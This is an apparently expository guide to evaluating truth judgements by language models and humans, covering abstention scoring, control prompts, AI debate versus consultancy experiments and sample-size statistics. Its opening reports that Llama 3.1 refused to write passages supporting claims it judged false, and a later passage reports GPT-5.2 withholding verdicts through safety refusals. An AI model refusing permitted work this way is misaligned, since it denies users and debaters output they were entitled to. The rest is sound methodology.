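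Models can have reasons to abstain more on one class than the other. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to write passages supporting or refuting claims, which a fact-checking system then used to search for evidence. The model sometimes refused to support claims it judged false, but readily wrote critical passages about the same claims. The system's final verdicts changed little, but in a debate such a refusal could leave one side without an argument.

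### What each scoring rule rewards

Most of the usual rules differ only in how much an abstention costs. If a wrong verdict costs 1 and an abstention costs c, the score on a class is

1 − (wrong verdicts + c × abstentions) / claims.

| Rule | True claims | False claims | Class gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention counts as an error (c = 1) | 76% | 48% | +28 |
| Abstention gets half credit (c = 0.5) | 78.5% | 68% | +10.5 |
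| Abstention costs a fifth of an error (c = 0.2) | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Abstention costs a tenth of an error (c = 0.1) | 80.5% | 84% | −3.5 |
| Abstentions excluded | 80% | 80% | 0 |

If a wrong answer loses 1 point and an abstention loses c points, a model with probability p of being right expects to lose 1 − p points by answering, so it should answer when p is above 1 − c. Counting abstentions as errors (c = 1) therefore rewards guessing on every claim. Half credit (c = 0.5) gives an abstention the same value as a coin toss, so a model that leans even slightly towards true or false still does better by answering. With c = 0.2, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

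Excluding abstentions rewards a model for answering only the easiest claims. A model that correctly judged one true claim and one false claim and abstained on the rest would score 100% on each class.

A stated penalty is the best rule when the tester knows the consequences of a missing verdict, for instance that a human fact-checker has to take over. The tester should fix the penalty before seeing the results and, ideally, tell the model what it is. If the consequences are unknown, the write-up can give the numbers of right verdicts, wrong verdicts and abstentions for each class, so that readers can calculate the score under any of these rules.

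Whether accuracy includes the claims a model declined to decide can change which model looks best. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* tested five models, all now old, on 61,514 claims in 30 languages and let them answer "no verdict". GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43.0% of claims, so its accuracy of 73.3% must refer only to the claims it answered. If the other accuracies were calculated the same way, the models compare as follows.

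| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on answered claims | Correct, share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% |

GPT-4o ranks first when only answered claims are counted, but third when all claims are counted, behind a much smaller model. On a later set of claims, from August 2024 to February 2025, it declined to give a verdict on 51.6%. It gave a verdict on only 917 of the 1,970 claims in that set about recent events, with 83.5% accuracy. The study doesn't report the share of claims answered separately for true and false claims.

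Another way to compare models or languages is to hold the error rate fixed and compare coverage, the share of questions answered. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) did this with multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. Seven models answered the questions they were most confident about first and stopped before their error rate exceeded their error rate on the full set of English questions. On average, they could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, partly because they were less accurate in those languages and partly because their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English.

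### An "unknown" option can create abstentions

Adding a third option to a true-or-false question changes how often a model answers, even when every claim is labeled true or false. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on two sets of logic problems, each with 250 true and 250 false conclusions. When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy on all claims fell by 19.8 points.

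The largest change was on the harder set, where GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2% and 69.4% of its answers were "Unknown". Its accuracy on the remaining claims was about 76%, so excluding the abstentions would turn a 39-point loss into a 14-point gain.

Models answered "Triangular" or "Cerulean" almost as often as "Unknown", so the word itself made little difference. One model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

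Ling and colleagues argue that the abstentions reflect bias rather than inability, because the models got about 66% of the abstained claims right when they could not abstain. But a judge that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. The models did tend to abstain on harder claims, since their accuracy on all the claims was 79% without the option. If the penalty for abstaining were below about 0.34, abstaining on this group would have been the better policy. The evidence is firmer that the option itself affects coverage, so a method and its baseline should either both have it or both lack it.

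### More roles or a larger model, on the same evidence

Abstention largely explains an unexpected result in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026). The study compares three ways of applying more computation to a claim: using a larger model, asking the same model five times, and giving several models different roles in a hearing.

It uses 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims that fact-checkers have investigated. Of these, 105 are labelled "supported", 105 "refuted", 45 "not enough information" and 45 "conflicting evidence". For the 90 claims in the last two groups, the correct response is to decline to call the claim true or false and to give the right reason. A model that always gives the same verdict would score at most 35%.

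For each claim, every procedure received the same packet of passages and could not search for more. Most packets held eight passages, a mix of the dataset's own evidence and passages on similar subjects written for other claims.

The hearing, which Pavlíček and colleagues call a Tribunal, works in four steps:

1. An advocate and a challenger separately propose findings for or against the claim, each with exact quotations.
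2. Software checks that the quotations appear in the passages.
3. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing which side it is meant to support.
4. Software admits the findings on which the auditor and the proposer agree, subject to some further rules. It then issues a verdict, called a certificate, or abstains if it has admitted nothing.

The table shows how many claims each procedure got right. For the Tribunal, an abstention counts as "not enough information".

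| Procedure | All (300) | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | Not enough information (45) | Conflicting (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one judge | 186 | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, one judge | 156 | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B, one judge | 157 | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B, one judge | 99 | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 74 | 83 | 33 | 6 |
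| Tribunal, Qwen 3.5 9B in every role | 164 | 69 | 61 | 34 | 0 |

#### Why the larger judge scored lower

The 27B judge got 30 fewer claims right than the 9B judge, a difference of 10 percentage points (95% interval 4.7 to 15.3). It answered "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93 for the 9B judge, but only five more of these answers were correct. When it chose true or false, it was right slightly more often, 81% of the time compared with 75%.

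Nearly all of the loss was on supported claims. With "supported" counted as true and "refuted" as false, A_T fell from 69% to 42%, while A_F stayed at about 70%. The 27B judge's A_T was low because it declined 59 of the 105 supported claims. It got 44 of the other 46 right.

One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and received eight months in jail. The passage described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, and the 27B judge declined to decide because the names were missing. The judges were prompted to answer "supported" only if the passages established the whole claim, so the larger model arguably followed its instructions better and lost points for it.

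This is weak evidence about model size in general. The researchers had developed the prompt with the 9B model, switched off reasoning and compressed all the models to run on one machine. The gap also depends on the mix of claims. In an earlier batch of 100 AVeriTeC claims from the same researchers, 17 were supported and 60 refuted. If the results were reweighted to match that batch, the two judges' accuracies would be about 66% and 62%, and the gap would shrink by more than half.

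#### The vote and the Tribunal

Asking the 9B judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, raised its score to 196. The gain was 3.3 points, with an interval of 0.3 to 6.7.

On its own, the Tribunal scored between 153 and 164, depending on which models filled the roles. With the 9B model in every role, it issued 166 certificates, of which 78% were correct, and abstained on 132 claims. The single 9B judge was right on 63 of those 132. The Tribunal's certificates were about as reliable as a judge's verdicts, so it scored lower mainly because it decided less often. It was also unlikely to get conflicting claims right, because a "conflicting" certificate required admitted findings on both sides. Only two of the 958 certificates in the study were "conflicting".

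The score rose to 195 when the Tribunal's certificate was used where there was one and the 9B judge's verdict was used otherwise. This corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 7 correct ones wrong. The vote of five scored almost the same and used a similar amount of compute.

The auditor largely determined how often the Tribunal decided. Hearings with the same auditor ended the same way on 85% to 95% of claims, whichever models proposed the findings. With 9B proposers, replacing a 9B auditor with a 27B one cut the number of supported claims judged correctly from 69 to 47. Replacing a 9B single judge with a 27B one had a similar effect.

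#### With the evidence withheld

In a second test, the packets contained only passages written for other claims, so a careful judge would normally decline to decide. The 9B judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge decided 21. The Tribunal decided 38 with the 9B model in every role and 25 with a 27B auditor.

Between 63% and 81% of these decisions matched the claim's label, possibly because the models remembered the facts or because some passages happened to be relevant. Others clearly misread the passages. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the all-9B Tribunal issued a "refuted" certificate based on a passage about a prank website called React 365.

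Comparing the two conditions suggests that the judges were about equally good at recognising missing evidence, and that the larger one had a stricter criterion for deciding. If deciding with the full packet counts as a hit and deciding without the evidence as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.5 for the 9B judge and 1.4 for the 27B judge, while the criterion, c, is 0.30 and 0.75. These values are rough because some claims lack decisive evidence even in the full packet.

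### Caution in frontier models

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a stronger model. The benchmark has 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. A language model wrote the claims and human annotators checked them. Each claim is labelled "real", "fake" or "ambiguous". Models see only the evidence available by a cutoff date, which is three days before the event's headline date, the headline date itself, or three days after it.

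GPT-5.2 was given 1,390 fake claims with evidence up to the headline date. It called 1,157 of them fake, 147 ambiguous and 3 real, and gave no output for the other 83. Its accuracy on fake claims (A_F) is 83.2% if ambiguous answers and missing outputs count as errors, and 99.7% if they are excluded.

Xu and colleagues attribute the empty outputs to safety refusals, but the test's length limit may have caused some of them. The standard test allowed only 128 tokens (word fragments) per answer, which cut off several models before they reached a verdict. When gpt-oss-120b was allowed 1,024 tokens, its average score rose from 26.1% to 72.1%.

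The breakdown covers only fake claims. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy with the same evidence was 76.3%, which implies about 73% on the real and ambiguous claims combined. Caution may explain errors on real claims too, but an error on an ambiguous claim usually means the model decided when it shouldn't have.

The benchmark also shows how much the value of caution depends on the labels. With evidence ending three days before the event, GPT-5.2 scored 47.6% against labels based on what turned out to be true and 80.7% against labels based on what the evidence could establish at the time. Because 84.2% of the second set of labels were "ambiguous", always answering "ambiguous" would have beaten all 18 models in the main comparison. Llama 3.3-70B scored only 23.7% because it kept answering "real" or "fake" without enough evidence.

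## Testing whether a method improves truth judgements

A method here is anything a tester hopes will improve truth judgements, such as a prompt, a debate or a vote. Question wording, option order and the rule for abstentions can each move a score by several points, as much as many methods gain. Before attributing a gain to the method, the tester has to keep those details fixed and rule out the effects of anything else that changed when the method was introduced.

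### Baselines and control prompts

| Comparison | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| The same claims with and without the method | One set of claims was easier |
| The judge's direct answer, without the method | The judge already knew the answers |
| A second run of the baseline | Verdicts vary from run to run |
| Irrelevant text of the same length | Any added text would have changed the verdicts |
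| A baseline given the same computation | Any extra computation would have helped as much |
| Prompts tuned on separate claims | The prompt fits peculiarities of the test claims |

Comparing a method with the judge's direct answers matters most when the judge is a capable model. A judge that scores 79% after a debate might have scored 85% without it, so the 79% alone doesn't show whether the debate helped.

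Testers too often skip the comparison with irrelevant text. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested whether French–English vocabulary notes helped a small model trained on French to answer English test questions, some of them yes–no questions. The notes seemed to add 5 to 9 points on three tasks, but part of that gain came from a change in the answer format. With the format fixed, the relevant notes added 2.33 points and unrelated notes added 2.60, so the translations contributed nothing. The unrelated message in the test by Kanaan and colleagues also shifted a model's criterion.

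*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends random text of matching length as a standard control for studies of examples in prompts. This control requires one extra pass through the model per item. If the method changes the length of the answer instead, the control has to change it too. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares a prompt that asks for academic citations with one that asks for an equally long answer without mentioning sources, because a longer answer has more room for citations anyway.

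A control prompt can also distort results. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models that read several candidate solutions to a problem did worse than models that solved it afresh. Similarly long solutions to unrelated problems caused much of the same loss. But 104 of the 192 wrong answers in this control condition matched an answer in the irrelevant text, so the text itself affected the answers. In a truth test, an unrelated debate that ends by calling some other claim false could similarly pull the judge towards "false".

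*Form, Not Content?* (2026) uses a control that keeps the task and layout of its code-repair prompts and replaces only the block of facts with empty filler. The pilot version accidentally destroyed the task, an error that makes any method look good by comparison, so it's worth reading a few control prompts in full before running thousands.

#### Longer arguments

Length can also bias a judge that compares arguments. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) noticed this when they had debaters revise their arguments after criticism. The revised arguments won more often, but they were also longer. When debaters wrote 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, a GPT-4 judge tended to prefer the longer ones. The researchers then capped every transcript at 900 words, allowing 300 words per turn for a single adviser and 150 for each of two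 debaters.

#### Computation and tuning

A debate uses many model calls, so a fair baseline should use as many. The simplest is a vote among repeated answers from the same judge. In the fixed-evidence study by Pavlíček and colleagues, such a vote did about as well as the hearing with a single judge as fallback.

If the debaters are stronger than the judge, the tester also needs to measure how accurate the judge is when the stronger model simply gives its answer. Otherwise the tester may credit the debate for knowledge the judge could have gained from the answer alone.

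Tuning can give a method an unfair advantage that is easy to miss. Someone who tries ten prompts on the test claims and reports the best one will usually find an improvement, even if all ten are equally good. Choosing the prompt on one set of claims and testing it on another avoids this. The baseline prompt should get the same amount of tuning.

### Repaired and damaged verdicts

If the baseline and the method are tested on the same claims, the tester can compare the two verdicts on each claim. A verdict is repaired if it goes from wrong under the baseline to right with the method, and damaged if it goes from right to wrong. Suppose a method changes verdicts in a set of 100 true and 100 false claims as follows.

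| | Right before | Repaired | Damaged | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true claims | 80 | 4 | 16 | 68 | −12 points |
| 100 false claims | 60 | 22 | 2 | 80 | +20 points |

The method raises accuracy on false claims by 20 points and lowers it on true claims by 12, so overall accuracy rises by 4 points on a balanced set. If 80% of the claims are false, it rises by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 12 = 13.6 points. If 80% are true, it falls by 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 points. The method breaks even when 62.5% of the claims are true.

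In the table, 38 of the 44 changed verdicts went from "true" to "false", which damages the verdict on a true claim and repairs it on a false one. Much of the effect is therefore a stricter criterion for answering "true". d′ also rises, from 1.10 to 1.31, but the stricter criterion alone could account for that if the spread of the evidence differs between the two classes.

#### Judges who start out wrong

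Studies of persuasion often group judges by their prior beliefs. This is useful, but it can make a method that gives judges no information appear to improve their accuracy. Suppose a method makes judges change 30% of their answers at random, whether right or wrong. Judges who began with 20% accuracy end with 38%, and judges who began with 80% end with 62%. Reporting only the first group would therefore show an 18-point gain.

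If a method corrects a share r of the wrong answers and makes the same share of the right answers wrong, accuracy changes from a to a + r(1 − 2a), which moves every judge towards 50%. To detect this, the tester can divide the number of corrected answers by the number that were wrong at the start, and the number of newly wrong answers by the number that were right at the start. If the two shares are equal, judges changed their minds equally often whether they were right or wrong.

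### Debate with human judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a test of debate in which they reported both kinds of change. Their judges chose between a true and a false statement, before and after hearing arguments. Each pair of statements belonged to one of ten general topics. For example, people first said whether they believed humans had ever built supersonic aircraft, then chose between a statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and one that it funded exploratory research and gave up.

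Some judges then read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one assigned to each statement. Others took part in a consultancy, where they questioned a single copy, the consultant, which argued for whichever statement it was assigned. The numbers of repaired and damaged answers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judges | Number | Right before | Right after | Repaired | Damaged |
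|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 6 | 2 |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy, right general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy, wrong general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 6 | 7 |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

Accuracy rose by 16 points after debate (p = 0.028) and fell slightly after consultancy. The debate group started below chance, so random changes of mind would have helped it a little, though they couldn't have taken it past 50%. Its changes weren't random, since judges corrected 35% of their wrong answers and switched away from 11% of their right ones. After consultancy, judges corrected 41% of their wrong answers and switched away from 44% of their right ones, about what random changes would give. Consultancy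 still raised the judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

The 16-point figure is probably too high. Two more groups read the same kind of debates before discussing them, and they gained 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. A ten-point gain is still a good result for reading a few hundred words.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked a fourth group of judges about a different statement on the same topic, and 58.4% chose correctly. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, but the interval runs from 49% to 67%, so this group may have done no better than chance.

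Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than having judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues grouped people in threes and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Among people who discussed the debate with others, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Consultancy is an imperfect control because debate judges could read twice as much argument: up to 600 words from two debaters with three 100-word turns each, compared with 300 from the consultant. There was also no group that answered twice with nothing to read in between, or with only irrelevant text. The researchers supplied the statements, and no experts in the subjects checked them.

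Because the judges made a forced choice, the experiment also can't show whether reading debates makes people more sceptical of single claims.

### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to eight language models. For five of these, the published figures show how many of each model's 190 to 198 answers changed.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Repaired | Damaged |
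|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 | 17 |

Only GPT-5.2's change is statistically significant. The three small open models all lost accuracy, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 18% of its wrong answers and changed 10% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its changes of mind carried some information. Its accuracy still fell because it started with 162 right answers and only 28 wrong ones. A judge that is usually right needs a much better method to improve its accuracy than a judge that is guessing. Carro and colleagues think the models probably knew many of the facts from training, which would leave little for a debate to add.

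#### Models told to believe something false

Carro and colleagues put a general belief, right or wrong, in the model's system prompt to get models that started out wrong. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Judge and method | Given the right belief | Given the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
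| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |

Consultancy with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge is an example of the problem described above. It beats debate by 15 points in the wrong-belief column, but Sonnet's overall accuracy fell from 51.5% to 48.0%. The consultant argued for the false statement as often as for the true one, so a judge that always accepted the consultant's argument would be right half the time, whatever its initial judgement. Sonnet accepted the argument often enough to pull accuracy in both groups towards 50%.

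Debate pushed Sonnet and GPT-5.2 the other way, further into whichever belief they had been given. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, it helped both groups, which a pull towards chance can't do. (The instructions told models to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Some of these differences may reflect how each model weighed the two orders, and not how well it judged the arguments.)

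Panels of models rarely improved accuracy. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these panels differed from the others in both their models and the personas the models played, so either difference could explain the gain.

#### One debate, two orders

For the small open models, whether debate seemed to work depended on the order of the arguments. These results are for judges given the right belief.

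| Judge | Before debate | Correct side first | Correct side second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% | 74.1% |

If the correct side had always gone first, debate would have appeared to help all three models, with an 18-point gain for Gemma. With the correct side always second, Gemma would have shown a 48-point loss on the same debates. Gemma sided with the first speaker about 83% of the time. Averaged over both orders, debate made all three models less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect.

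### Debates about COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge each of 121 claims about COVID-19 as true or false. The judges held either mainstream views or sceptical ones, such as that the virus was man-made and masks don't work. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

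Debate seems to work the same way in both studies. The counts for Rahman and colleagues are also reconstructed from percentages.

| Study and method | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
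| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |

Debate corrected no more wrong answers than a lone consultant did. It did better only because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. An opponent apparently helps mainly by keeping people from being talked out of correct answers.

#### A consultant who is right half the time

Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant's side at random, and judges' answers shifted substantially toward that side. Accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. The overall accuracy of 60% is an average of the 84% and 37%, so it depends on how often the consultant is right.

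If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would be about 70%, the same as after debate. With a more accurate consultant, they would do better than after debate. Random assignment is a reasonable way to model an adviser with unknown motives, but it understates how well judges would do with an honest model that usually knows the answer.

Differences between the two groups of judges also weaken the comparison between debate and consultancy. The debate judges were 51 of the 68 people who had already done the consultancy sessions, and Rahman and colleagues picked them for thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasons. They were therefore more practised and more careful than the consultancy group. Their starting accuracy was only two points higher, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, but careful people may well learn more from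 any set of arguments. The seven-point gain within the debate sessions is safer evidence than the ten-point lead over consultancy.

#### True and false claims

The study doesn't report results separately for true and false claims in its text or tables. It breaks accuracy down by the judge's beliefs, by initial confidence and by the consultant's side. It also counts how many people changed their answer, but it combines changes from "true" to "false" with changes in the other direction.

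Rahman and colleagues balanced the numbers of true and false claims that judges received, so the base rate can't have produced the seven-point gain. But the gain could still differ between true and false claims. Overall accuracy would rise by seven points if accuracy rose by seven points on both classes, or if it rose by 20 points on false claims and fell by 6 on true ones. The second result would mean that debate mostly made judges more inclined to call claims false.

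The gap matters more for a follow-up with model judges, which used 146 true and 37 false claims about the climate. A judge that always answered "true" would score 80% on that set.

### A prompt for entertainment news

A May 2026 test of prompts by Huiqian Lai avoids several of these problems. Lai's paper *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* had found that DeepSeek-V3.2 called 249 of 1,421 genuine entertainment articles fake. Lai then looked for a prompt that would reduce these false alarms, starting with a pilot on 37 of the articles.

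Three of the prompts added reminders, for instance that public records can often confirm celebrity news. These reminders didn't reliably help, which suggests that extra text alone wasn't enough. A fourth prompt, which told the model to act as an expert fact-checker of entertainment news, did much better.

For the main test, Lai ran both the original prompt and the new expert prompt on the 249 articles that DeepSeek had misjudged. When the original prompt was rerun, DeepSeek corrected its verdict on 94 of them, even at temperature 0. The rerun was essential because a comparison with the old results could have credited the expert prompt with those corrections as well. Of the 155 articles that the original prompt still got wrong, the expert prompt got 77 (49.7%) right.

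A more lenient model would also call more genuine articles real, so Lai tested both prompts on 347 fake entertainment articles. The share that DeepSeek labelled fake went from 51.3% to 53.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If the prompt had merely made the model more likely to answer "real", that share should have fallen.

Lai didn't run the new prompt on the 1,172 genuine articles that DeepSeek had judged correctly, so we don't know how many of those verdicts it would reverse. Reversing just 5% of them would create 59 new false alarms, compared with the 77 it corrected. The main test also included the 37 pilot articles. Even if the prompt corrected all 37, it still corrected 40 of the other 118, or 34%, so the overlap can't explain the result.

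The same expert prompt did not improve GPT-5.2's accuracy. In a pilot with 44 articles, GPT-5.2 wrongly called 33 of them fake under the original prompt. The expert prompt corrected 3 of those verdicts but made 7 others wrong.

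## Sample size, paired tests and imperfect scorers

With GPT-5.2, the expert prompt corrected three verdicts and introduced seven new errors. Ten changed verdicts are too few to tell whether the prompt lowers accuracy or has no effect on it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

### The standard error of a class accuracy

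If a model judges a share a of n claims correctly, the standard error of that share is

√(a × (1 − a) / n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy the tester would find with an unlimited supply of similar claims. At 70% correct on 100 claims, it is about 4.6 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 61% to 79%.

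The class gap is subject to sampling error from both accuracies. If the true and false claims are independent, its standard error is √(SE_T² + SE_F²), or about 6.5 points with 100 claims per class and 70% accuracy on each. The gap must therefore be nearly 13 points for its 95% interval to exclude zero. Balanced accuracy has half the standard error of the gap, about 3.2 points.

The smaller class limits how precisely the gap between A_T and A_F can be measured. On the financial claims, GPT-4.1's A_T is based on 23 claims and has a standard error of 9.6 points, while its A_F is based on 121 claims and has a standard error of 2.3 points. The standard error of the gap is therefore 9.9 points, and adding more false claims could not reduce it below 9.6.

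With very few claims the formula gives nonsense. The fact-checker in *CAAFC* recognised 6 of 8 true claims, so its 95% interval would run from 45% to 105%. If it had recognised all eight, the standard error would be zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known accuracies and found that the standard 95% interval was too narrow even with 100 questions, where it contained the right value 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

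[a + z²/2n ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 6 of 8 it runs from 41% to 93%, and for 8 of 8 from 68% to 100%. Common statistics software includes it.

All these intervals treat the claims as a sample from a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions like them. For a fixed set, the only uncertainty is how the model's answers vary from run to run, so the interval is narrower. A difference between two models can therefore be clear on the fixed set but not for the wider population. Most truth tests are meant to measure accuracy on the wider population, which should be stated in the write-up.

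Many papers give no interval of either kind. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) audited 628 papers and found that only 46% to 67% reported any uncertainty, depending on who coded them.

### How many claims to collect

Measuring an accuracy of a in one class to within ±w takes a × (1 − a) × (1.96/w)² claims from that class. At 70% accuracy, that is about 320 claims for ±5 points and 900 for ±3. Measuring the gap between the two classes to within ±5 points takes about 650 claims in each class.

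Comparing a method with its baseline on the same claims takes fewer than comparing them on separate sets. Let r be the share of verdicts the method repairs and d the share it damages. The change in accuracy is r − d, with a standard error of √[(r + d − (r − d)²) / n]. To detect a change of δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

n = 7.85 × (r + d − δ²) / δ²

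claims, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². This is the sample-size formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives for paired comparisons, applied to answers that are either right or wrong. The table shows the approximate number of claims needed in each class.

| Share of verdicts that change | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 310 | 70 |
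| 20% | 1,740 | 620 | 150 |
| 30% | 2,610 | 930 | 230 |

Without pairing, detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 claims per class for the baseline and another 1,250 per class for the method.

Miller gives an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. A truth test needs that many true claims and that many false ones, because the tester is looking for changes confined to one class.

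Asking each question several times also helps. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. Further repeats add little because they can't remove the chance variation that comes from which questions are in the test.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells testers to report uncertainty and to choose the number of items with a power analysis (a calculation like the one above). It is official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document also suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test, though it calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that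 the absolute size of each set matters more. A tester who split 100 claims per class this way would have 20 to 30 per class for the final test, with a standard error of 8 to 10 points. For a small truth test, I would use 20% to 30% of the claims for tuning and keep 70% to 80% for the final test.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the standard way to decide whether the difference between the repaired and damaged counts in the previous section's invented example could be due to chance. It uses only the verdicts that changed. If the method had no effect on accuracy, each changed verdict would be equally likely to have been repaired or damaged. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

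For the true claims, 4 of the 20 changed verdicts are repairs. Four heads or fewer appear in 6,196 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 coin tosses, a share of 0.0059. Doubling that share to count equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 0.012.

| Claims | Repaired | Damaged | Change in accuracy | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 true | 4 | 16 | −12 points | 0.012 |
| 100 false | 22 | 2 | +20 points | 0.00004 |
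| All 200 | 26 | 18 | +4 points | 0.29 |

A tester who pooled the classes would report no significant effect, although the method changed 44 of 200 verdicts and there is good evidence of an effect in each class. The pooled p-value is correct, but it applies only to whether accuracy changed on a set with equal numbers of true and false claims.

Some papers use an approximation instead of the exact test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, calculates (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the two counts of changed answers, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution. For the counts above, this gives p-values of about 0.014, 0.0001 and 0.29. There is little reason to approximate when the counts are small, because the exact test takes one line of code.

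The p-value is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with a method that fixes eight of 20 problems and breaks one. The p-value is 0.04 and accuracy rises by 35 points, but a rough 95% interval for the rise runs from 10 to 60 points.

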